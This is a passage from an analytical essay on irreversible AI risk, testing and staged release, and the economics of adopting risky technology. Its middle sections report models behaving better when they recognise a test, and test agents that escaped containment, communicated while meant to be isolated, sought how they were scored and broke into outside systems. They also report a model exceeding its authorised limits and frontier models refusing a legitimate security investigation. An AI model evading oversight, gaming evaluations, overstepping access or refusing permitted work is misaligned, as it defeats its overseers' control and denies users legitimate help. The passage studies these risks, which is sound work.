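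Before the Trinity test, physicists could at least compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, but AI researchers have no equivalent calculation. The argument so far identifies a gap in the evidence but gives no probability of disaster. Jakub Kraus wrote in Lawfare in December 2025 that the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

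### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem in the theory of *online learning*, in which a program repeatedly meets a situation, chooses an action and learns from the result. They measure its *regret*, the gap between its performance and that of a reference strategy. The usual goal is for the average regret per step to shrink towards zero. A program that makes a thousand mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard, but a thousand is far too many if any one of them could be fatal.

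Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all such guarantees assume that the program can recover from every error. They replaced the usual sum of rewards with a product. Let μₜ be the chance that the program avoids catastrophe at step *t*, if it has avoided it so far. Its chance of getting through *T* steps is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

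If each step is 99.9 percent safe, a program of 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a program of 10,000 steps has less than a 0.005 percent chance. The total risk across all steps therefore has to approach zero, which a low average risk per step does not guarantee.

Trial and error cannot ensure that a program avoids irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A program has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and after that it cannot go back.

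The program can do better if it can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that a mentor alone is not enough. In the worst case, a program that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The guarantee returns under two further assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must come from a known family of strategies that is simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations. If *x* is the present situation, *x*′ an earlier one and π the mentor's strategy, the second assumption is

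|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

Using the advice from the earlier situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a fixed number *L* times the difference between the two situations. Under these assumptions, the program's extra risk compared with the mentor and how often it needs help both fall towards zero over time.

The 2025 paper extends the result to programs that must also earn rewards, in a world that never resets and never presents exactly the same situation twice. But the guarantee improves slowly: if it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the upper limit on average regret after *T* steps shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Halving this limit takes 16 times as many steps if *n* is 1 and about 4 million times as many if *n* is 10. This is a worst-case limit, and a real program may learn much faster.

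A surgeon would make a good mentor for a surgical robot, but it is much harder to find one for an AI whose plans no human can judge. The proofs also cover only a program that asks for help when its rules require it, not one that hides what it is doing. The second assumption is close to the point on which Yudkowsky and his critics disagree. If an AI that could seize power is in a very different situation from any earlier AI, the distance is large and the formula gives no guarantee, but if each model differs only slightly from the last, experience with earlier models carries over.

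### The case for releasing models step by step

Critics of the first-critical-try argument think that experience with earlier models will apply to later ones. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and correct the faults that appear in use. This form of staged release is called *iterative deployment*.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, changes the story of Bob to match. There would be many Bobs, working first as interns, then as managers and perhaps as real mayors, before anyone put one in charge of a country. To take everyone by surprise, all of them would have to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The early ones would also have to pass up every smaller opportunity and leave the takeover to a later model. The researcher finds this possible but very unlikely, and expects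 to see failures of growing size along the way. If disaster came anyway, people would have had many chances and missed them all. The opening post also objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which all is lost. Clara Collier takes a similar position in *More Was Possible*, an unfavourable review of the book. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which disputes her review, she thinks slow and continuous progress would give people "more than one shot at the goal".

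Commenters on the non-review replied that developers can improve their monitoring after every failure, but that the improved version is not really tested until an AI could take over. An AI that planned to take over would have good reason to wait until then. One commenter conceded that it might try too early if it expected a more capable successor to replace it, which would give people a warning.

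Gradual progress in AI does not rule out a sudden change in its behaviour. In the simulated world without CFC controls, a steady rise in chlorine led to a sudden collapse of ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere. But chemists can explain that collapse reaction by reaction, and nobody can explain a sudden change in an AI's behaviour in that way, so the critics are right to ask for evidence of a threshold. Their assumption that a concealed fault would be noticed in time is weaker, because concealment would prevent people from noticing it.

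### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety required each round of road trials to be only somewhat larger than the last.

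Some people think testing before release would filter out dangerous AI systems. An organisation would give an AI power over anything important only after it had proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, it would be sent back to the workshop the same day. On this view, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because it takes its instructions literally, would never get enough power to do so.

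Narayanan and Kapoor regard an AI that deliberately deceives its testers as an engineering problem. Developers can catch deception by examining the inside of a model and by using other AI systems. They also have defences that work even if alignment fails, such as strict limits on what a system may access, automatic shut-offs and designs that make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which had an estimated 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question.

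Their own examples show how much testing can miss. A tool from the software company Epic predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected them. Tests before release missed both faults. The chatbot's fault seems obvious in hindsight, but errors like the sepsis tool's are hard to catch in complex models. People discovered both faults through use, which supports learning from experience. But many hospitals had adopted the sepsis tool before an outside study showed in 2021 how poorly it performed.

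The filter also works only if people control what an AI can access. In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had given them more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this calls for better security and for *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. That is a good answer for harms a society can recover from.

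### Whether smaller harms would bring action

Even if smaller failures came first, they would help only if people acted on them. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects events that changed, or might have changed, how governments treated a technology. It rates how relevant each event was to the feared risk and how much harm the event did.

| Event | Relevance | Harm | What followed |
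|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | High | Too small to measure | Stricter rules, and no new American plants begun for decades |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | High | Significant | The Montreal Protocol |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Low for modified crops | Significant | More opposition to modified crops and a de facto European halt |
| Possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, 2019 | Unclear | Millions of deaths | No significant policy change |

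The size of the response had little to do with the size of the harm. The accident at Three Mile Island did no measurable harm to anyone, but it happened when the nuclear industry was already cancelling plants and facing stricter regulation. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, yet it helped campaigners against modified crops. The cases are not a random sample, and AI Impacts warns that it checked some of them less thoroughly than others. It also counts the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, although governments adopted the convention two months before the British paper appeared. Even so, the list gives reason to doubt that a medium-sized AI disaster would automatically lead to useful rules.

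### Why AI is easier to test, and why it is harder

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called *weights*, and developers can copy it exactly. They can ask a thousand copies the same question, or change one detail of a task and compare the results. If a new version behaves badly, they can return to the old one. Developers can therefore make comparisons, repeat tests and usually contain any harm, as a controlled experiment requires.

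The number of test runs limits what testers can learn. By the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. A model given a million similar tasks a day could therefore still fail 300 times daily. This hardly matters for ordinary faults, because users will soon report them. But the 10,000 runs may not include a real opportunity for a takeover attempt, and more runs of the same kind would not supply one. Going back to an earlier version of the model does not return stolen data or undo anything else the model did while it was running.

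Test results also go out of date quickly. Developers replace their models within months, and a small adjustment can noticeably change how a model behaves, whereas a molecule of CFC-12 made in 1990 was identical to one made in 1930. Users connect models to new tools and put them to uses that the testers never tried.

Testers must also decide what to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicines. A new drug may damage the liver more often than expected, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to count it. The paper argues that frontier AI could cause some harms nobody has thought of, so nobody can test for them or give them a probability. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance experts estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something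 similar for terrorist attacks. This would identify some harms nobody had thought of, but their probabilities would still be guesses.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The best-designed study of a dangerous AI ability so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to either a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. Both groups then attempted a series of harmless but realistic tasks.

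About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the main series, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Combining the task results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

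Only about nine people finished the series, so the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. It is still far better evidence than a written exam, because participants did the physical work themselves and there was a control group. The trial tested only one ingredient of a catastrophe, since an attacker would also need materials and a way to avoid attention. AI might also help an expert more or less than it helps a beginner. Developers have released much more capable models since mid-2025. Repeating the trial for each new generation would be possible but slow, and people might stop using a model before its results came out.

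### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found signs that AI models behave better when they think they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The models they studied write out their reasoning before they answer. During one training run, the share of cases in which that reasoning mentioned a possible test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Models were also less likely to act covertly when they took a situation to be a test.

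A passing result is harder to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested. Suppose one in ten new models has a serious hidden fault, and that tests catch 90 percent of the faulty ones and never raise a false alarm. About 1 percent of the models that pass are then faulty. But if the faulty models usually recognise the test, so that only 20 percent of them fail it, about 8 percent of the models that pass are faulty, only slightly below the 10 percent before testing.

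The figure of 20.6 percent counts only what the model wrote down, and a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The figure also does not show that the model planned to deceive anyone. Many evaluations are unrealistic, and a model may notice this as a person would. Developers can make their tests more realistic or compare them with records of ordinary use. Training a model until it passes is riskier, because it may remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. One commenter on the non-review worries that researchers who try to reduce the rate of bad behaviour to zero will treat every reduction as progress.

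### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 an evaluation of hacking ability became a real attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The intruder had stolen credentials for the company's cloud services and other internal systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company found no sign of tampering with the models and data it offers the public. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. They had left the environment of an internal test.

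METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents' main aim had been to find out how the test was scored. The test had created the danger it was meant to measure, much as the field trial on Wardang Island released the rabbit virus it was meant to study.

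Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the way the test was managed and warns against inflated claims about what AI can do. Recorded Future is a security company with a commercial interest, but its explanation does not conflict with METR's. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but the lack of it does not explain why so many of them joined in.

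Ten days later, on 30 July, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident dated from April. One of the models had planted software that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents offer some support to both sides of the argument. The harm was small and repairable, and it came well before anything like a takeover, as critics of the first-critical-try argument would expect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the stolen credentials and changing the alarm system so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI traced the attack about nine days after it began, whereas the ozone hole went unnoticed for years. But two leading developers had failed to contain their tests, and one failure had started months before the public heard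 of it. With a more capable system, one such failure might be enough to cause irreversible harm.

### A model that stayed in the laboratory

In September 2026, testing before release caught a serious fault in an AI model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a valuable product launch as a result.

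The model showed the fault openly enough for testers to see it, so the case is little evidence of whether tests can find faults that a model conceals. No one can count the faults that the same tests missed. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so a model can do harm even when it is withheld from the public. For the most dangerous abilities, people may be exposed to harm as soon as a company first runs the model with access to tools.

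### Released weights

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can correct the model, restrict it or switch it off. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, run it without supervision and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company can no longer control those copies, and the same is true if someone steals the weights. Publication is therefore irreversible for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and it ends any staged release because the developer has no later step at which to stop.

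The harm from a published AI model may fade, unlike the harm from a gene drive that wipes out a species. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in software, for instance, the danger falls as people repair them. But a developer who publishes a model's weights is betting that nobody will later find a dangerous use that the tests missed, including uses that become possible only with further training or better tools.

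Narayanan and Kapoor see advantages in publishing models, because it lets independent researchers study how they work and keeps everyone from depending on a few companies and sharing the same weaknesses. They also admit that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if such an AI is possible. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of how open models can help. When the company tried to analyse the attack, it first used frontier models, which refused because their safeguards did not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion. According to Axios, it then turned to GLM, a Chinese model whose weights are public.

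Publishing a model's weights helps defenders as well as attackers, and for most models the benefits may well outweigh the harms. The case for waiting is stronger when a new model has a dangerous ability that no public model has. The developer can publish the weights later, after some months of supervised use, but cannot take them back once they are public.

### Slow harms

AI could also do damage without any single event to warn people. They might come to depend on it for work they once did themselves, or lose skills they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who only watches an automatic system gets little practice, but has to take over in unusual situations, when the work is hardest.

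Early evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the tool before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The study had no comparison clinics, and the two groups of patients may have differed, so it cannot show that the tool caused the decline. If it did, nobody would have noticed while doctors were using the tool.

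*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay, compares the harms of AI systems with those of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals used in rainwear and food packaging. Toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay also draws on the history of low-dose radiation, where nobody can tell afterwards which of the exposed people it harmed. A hiring program that always ranks certain applicants slightly lower may do as much damage over the years as one that rejects them outright, but it is harder to notice, and no single applicant could prove the harm.

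This comparison is a reason to start measuring early. Researchers could not find people without fallout in their bodies, and they may soon struggle to find students or doctors who have never worked with AI. Testing what people can do without AI, starting now and repeating the tests every few years, would give researchers a baseline, as the ozone readings at Halley did. Researchers could also randomly assign access to AI within a school or hospital, which they could never do with fallout.

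The essay identifies two limits to comparing AI with radiation and chemicals. The physics of radiation stays the same and the number of chemicals is limited, but AI models keep multiplying and changing, so a risk measured for one model may not apply to the next. Many AI systems also produce text and images, so restricting them raises questions of free expression that do not arise for an industrial solvent.

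Researchers measure radiation in sieverts, but they have no unit for exposure to AI, and an hour of asking for explanations may affect a student differently from an hour of copying answers. Radium stayed in the dial painters' bones for life, whereas people can stop using AI and practise again. People can therefore recover from lost skills more easily than from radiation, as long as someone still has the skill and can teach it. If a profession stopped training beginners because AI did their work, it could have no one left to teach the skill within one working lifetime.

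### The five dates

| Event | Loss of control | Dependence and lost skills |
|---|---|---|
| First use | None known of an AI able to take control permanently | Late 2022 for chatbots with a mass public |
| First warning | By 1960 | 1983, for automation in general |
| First detected harm | None; the intrusions of 2026 were small and repairable | 2025, on early evidence |
| First binding rule | The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 | None specific to this harm |
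| Expected recovery | None, if the loss were permanent | Unknown; perhaps years of retraining |

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with afterwards, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

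## How fast to adopt a technology that may do irreversible harm

People who agree that a technology might do permanent harm can still disagree about whether to hold back until researchers know more or to widen its use and watch what happens. Economists have built several models of how fast to adopt such a technology, and they reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm. *Learning by waiting* means finding out through time and continued research while use stays at its present scale. *Learning by doing* means finding out by using more of the technology. Waiting achieves little if only use can reveal the harm, and rapid adoption is a poor way to learn if the harm takes decades to show.

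### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that if people may learn more later, leaving the land alone has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for someone who does not mind risk. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Claude Henry, a French economist, published similar work in the same year as Arrow and Fisher.

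In a two-period example, a new technology earns 10 in each period of safe use but has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Nobody can withdraw it after release. If it is harmful and released in the first period, it earns 10 in that period and costs 120 in the second. A technology first released in the second period earns 10 if safe and immediately costs 120 if harmful. Gains and losses are proportional to the scale of use.

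| Decision in the first period | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 | 7 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | No release | 0 |
| Release at one tenth of full scale, if this reveals the truth | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 | 8.8 |
| Release at one tenth, learn nothing and stay there | 0.1 × 7 | 0.7 |

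If waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful, it is better than immediate release. It gives up 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 12, for a net gain of 2. Someone who ignored the possibility of learning would compare 7 with 0 and release the technology at once. Immediate release would be better only if the chance of harm were below 1 in 12. If the harm were 1,200 instead of 120, that threshold would fall to 1 in 120.

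If people can learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it, waiting has no value. The decision-maker knows no more in the second period than in the first, and releasing the technology then would lose 3 on average, so it is never used. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original 1974 model assumed information would arrive over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore needs to explain what people would learn during it.

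A small trial can capture nearly all the value of waiting, but only if it is very informative. Suppose instead that a trial at one tenth of full scale has a one in ten chance of revealing a harm that exists. If the trial finds no harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. That is still too high to justify releasing the rest, so the trial is worth 0.7, the same as a trial that reveals nothing. If the chance of detection always equals the scale of use, the best first release is 92 percent of full scale rather than a small trial. Small first steps make sense when they are much more informative than their size suggests, as the laboratory test of chlorine reactions on ice was for the ozone hole.

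Delay can do irreversible harm too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. In the example, waiting costs only some income, and it is the better choice only while the loss from a period's delay is below 12. But delaying a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes might lead to tens of thousands of deaths a year. If delay causes deaths, the loss from it can easily exceed the expected harm.

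### When the catastrophe may already be on its way

The example assumes that any harm appears by the second period. But when the first warning about CFCs came, decades of emissions were already on their way to the stratosphere. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models this kind of delay. A planner raises or lowers some quantity, such as the greenhouse gases in the air or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay. The planner can see the catastrophe but not when it was triggered.

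The planner in the model is like a skater on thin ice. After the first crack, the ice may hold long enough for the skater to turn back, and the damage depends on how far the skater is from shore when the ice breaks. But unlike a skater who hears the crack, the planner does not know when it has happened.

Earlier economists mostly assumed either that the catastrophe was certain to come sooner or later, or that it would strike as soon as anyone crossed the threshold, so that every level already tried was known to be safe. Liski and Salanié address the cases between these extremes using what they call the *legacy* of the past, the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

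The legacy, meaning the chance that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe that is yet to arrive, falls as years pass without one. Suppose a single step triggers a catastrophe with probability *w*, and the delay before it arrives is exponential with a mean of *m* years. A triggered catastrophe that has not yet arrived then has the same chance of arriving in each year.

1. If the step triggered a catastrophe, the chance of *t* quiet years is e^(−*t*/*m*).
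2. If it did not, the quiet years were certain.
3. By Bayes' rule, the legacy after *t* quiet years is *w*e^(−*t*/*m*) / (*w*e^(−*t*/*m*) + 1 − *w*).

The table shows the result for a step that had a 20 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe.

| Quiet years since the step | Legacy if the average delay is 10 years | Legacy if the average delay is 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 18% |
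| 10 | 8% | 17% |
| 20 | 3% | 14% |
| 30 | 1% | 12% |

Twenty years without visible harm are good evidence of safety if the harm takes about ten years to appear, but weak evidence if it takes fifty. The timing of adoption also matters. Suppose that a technology is adopted in two equal steps, that each adds 20 percentage points to the original chance of crossing the threshold, and that harm appears ten years after the crossing on average. If both steps happened ten years ago and no harm has appeared, the chance that the threshold has already been crossed is now 20 percent. If one step happened ten years ago and the other today, the chance is 31 percent, even though the level of use is the same. A clean record at a given scale is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the technology spread recently and fast.

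### Why a high legacy can lead to caution or to fatalism

A planner who thinks that a catastrophe is probably on its way could reasonably retreat to limit the damage, or decide that restraint has become pointless. Liski and Salanié show that either can be right, depending on how a further step would do harm. If no catastrophe is on its way, the step might trigger one. If one is already on its way, the step can only make it worse. Let π be the legacy, *h* the chance that the step triggers a catastrophe if none is on its way, *D* the damage a catastrophe would do, and *D*′ the damage that the step would add to it. Leaving out the discount for the delay, the expected cost of the step is

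(1 − π) × *h* × *D* + π × *D*′.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 and that the next step has a 5 percent chance of triggering one.

| | Cost of the step at a legacy of 10% | Cost of the step at a legacy of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The step adds 1 to a catastrophe already on its way | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| The step adds 20 | 6.5 | 17 |

In the upper row, the step adds less harm as the legacy rises. A planner who would gain 3 from it should stop at a legacy of 10 percent but carry on at 80 percent, enjoying the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In the lower row, the step adds more harm as the legacy rises, so the planner should become more cautious. CFCs were closer to the lower row, because although the gas already in the air would go on destroying ozone, every further tonne added to the loss.

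In a simulated epidemic, the planner weighs economic output against deaths and fears that the health system will collapse. The legacy is the probability that past infections have already set a collapse in motion. When the planner cares mostly about output and infections start at 32 on the model's scale, they rise to 50 if there is no legacy, and the stopping point moves towards 110 as the legacy approaches certainty. When the planner cares mostly about deaths and infections start at 230, the best policy is a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is high. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes confident that none is on its way and lets infections return to 230, a level already tried, but no higher, so a single consistent policy can include stopping and later resuming.

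Fatalism can be extreme. In the paper's simplest climate example, carbon emissions bring a constant benefit per tonne, and cutting them costs more than it saves in damage from a catastrophe already triggered. If the legacy is above a critical value, the planner should emit as much as possible forever, which makes the catastrophe certain. Much of this result comes from assuming constant benefits, but it shows how much depends on whether retreat would help. The worst one-time catastrophes may be closest to the fatalist case. If a disaster would be equally bad at any scale of use, as extinction might be, further use adds no damage once the disaster has been triggered. The same reasoning supports great caution while the legacy is low, because *D* is then enormous.

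The model rests on assumptions that do not hold everywhere. If there is no delay, there is no legacy, and a planner who has reached a risky level without trouble can stay there. If researchers could detect the trigger, they would know whether a catastrophe was already on its way. The model also assumes that the planner can always retreat, but nobody can recall a self-spreading organism or published model weights. Finally, it assumes that retreat softens a triggered catastrophe but cannot delay or cancel it, and fatalism would be harder to defend if it could.

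Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had milder Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. On their reading, Swedish officials thought the worst was already coming. This explanation works only if restrictions could do little to limit the damage, because otherwise the same belief should have made Sweden stricter.

### Adoption when waiting teaches

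Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply learning by waiting to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, the economy has many sectors, and each can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. They learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

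In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to accelerate once a disaster looks unlikely. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

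| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | After about 18 years | 35 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% | After about 9 years | 48 years | 59 years |

In this analysis, a better technology takes longer to spread, which seems odd but has two explanations. First, damage is assumed to grow with capability, so a disaster involving a more powerful technology is worse. Second, faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. In the table, adoption of the faster-improving technology still starts earlier because it becomes useful sooner.

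Some of the initial delay comes from the example's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters would gain almost nothing. If it were 20 percent better from the start, then in the slower-growth case, under the same formula, the first sectors would adopt after about 3 years instead of 18, and the last after about 35 years instead of 43. The advice to finish slowly therefore depends less on this assumption than the advice to start late.

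If every sector can switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that using the technology early may help people learn about it, which could justify trying it in a few sectors. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Their assumption that learning does not depend on use suits harms that researchers can study in a laboratory or foresee by analysis, but not a harm that would appear only once millions of people relied on the technology.

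### Adoption when only use teaches

The economist Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a real harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Nobody learns anything without adoption, while full adoption ensures that everybody knows by the second period whether the harm is real.

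The table uses his model to show how much to adopt in the first period, without discounting. It assumes that full adoption earns 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, also causes 50 in damage per period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If people cannot learn | If use teaches and adoption is reversible | If use teaches and adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | Full | 71% |
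| 22% | None | Full | 44% |
| 25% | None | Full | None |
| 35% | None | None | None |

If adoption is reversible, the choice is between full adoption and none. At a 25 percent risk of harm, full adoption loses 2.5 on average in the first period. But it reveals whether the technology is safe, and the 75 percent chance that it is adds 7.5 on average in the second period, which outweighs the loss.

If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption is best at middling risks. The prospect of learning more makes an optimistic planner more careful, because holding some use back limits the damage if AI proves harmful. It can also lead a slightly pessimistic planner to adopt some AI rather than none. In this example, the January 2024 manuscript recommends partial adoption up to a risk of 27 percent. But at 25 percent, the release it recommends would lose about 1 on average, so adopting nothing is better.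 The limit should be about 23 percent, so partial adoption is still best at middling risks, but over a narrower range than the manuscript gives.

These partial releases are large because smaller trials reveal less in this model. Gans's result therefore supports cautious staged release less than it first appears to. The support would be stronger if small groups of early users revealed most faults, as they often do with software.

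Gans also considers "lab learning", in which information arrives at a fixed rate even if no one adopts the technology. This never gives a reason to adopt sooner, and it can give a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same result, so the two models differ mainly on the factual question of where evidence of harm comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when the technology behaves the same way outside the lab, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, a test might show that students cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools would reorganise around it.

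For one-time catastrophes, the most doubtful assumption is that full adoption reveals any harm by the next period. Nearly everyone was exposed to fallout, but this did not reveal the cancers it caused, and CFC use grew for decades without revealing any harm until the ozone hole opened. If the harm takes longer than a period to appear, early adoption adds to the lasting harm, and people learn little from it.

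Gans recommends preparing for harm as well as looking for signs of it. Governments can invest in ways to reduce the damage, which also makes it less urgent to learn about the technology by using it. They can also support several designs of AI, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. Collingridge wanted to keep several technical options open for much the same reason.

### When others share the cost

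These policies suit a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses, but the people who choose a technology usually don't consider everyone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms receive all the income from the new technology but bear only part of the damage, so they adopt it too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, if the uses most harmful to society do the least damage to the firms. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this, but the government would need to know the size of that damage in every sector. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

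*Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models a similar conflict between generations. Each generation lives for two periods and decides while young whether to use a risky technology. Only the young benefit from it, but a catastrophe hurts everyone alive. If one generation uses the technology without a catastrophe, the next becomes more confident that it is safe and more likely to use it, which puts the first generation at risk in its old age.

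A generation may use the technology too readily because others bear part of the harm, or because it expects the next generation to take the risk anyway and wants the benefits first. It may also be too cautious, because it ignores what later generations would learn from its use and fears encouraging them to use the technology too. Many patterns of behaviour are stable in the model, some too risky and some too cautious.

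Whether generations are too cautious with a dangerous technology or take too much risk depends on whether the damage is permanent. Suppose the benefit is a tenth of the damage a catastrophe does to one generation in one period, a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe half the time people use it, and everyone counts next period's gains and losses at 90 percent of their value. If the damage lasts one period, a planner who cares about all generations would use the technology when the chance that it is dangerous is below 38 percent. The generations stop somewhere between 14 and 36 percent, so they are too cautious. If the damage is permanent, the planner's limit falls to about 5 percent, but the generations' limit falls only to between 9 and 14 percent, so every stable pattern of use is too risky. The generations no longer hurry to take the benefits first, because a catastrophe would still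 harm them in old age, but they still ignore most of the people it would hurt.

Generations in this model can only use the technology or leave it alone, and they learn nothing from waiting. If research could reveal the danger, or if a generation could run a small trial, the planner and the generations might both do better. Pitsuwan also finds that when people discount the future heavily and a catastrophe is temporary, giving the old some say in the decision can reduce excessive risk-taking, but giving them half or more of the power makes society too cautious.

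### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators seldom know in advance whether they will learn more about a technology by waiting or by letting it be used. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and both the firm and the regulator learn more about which it is as its scale grows and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator.

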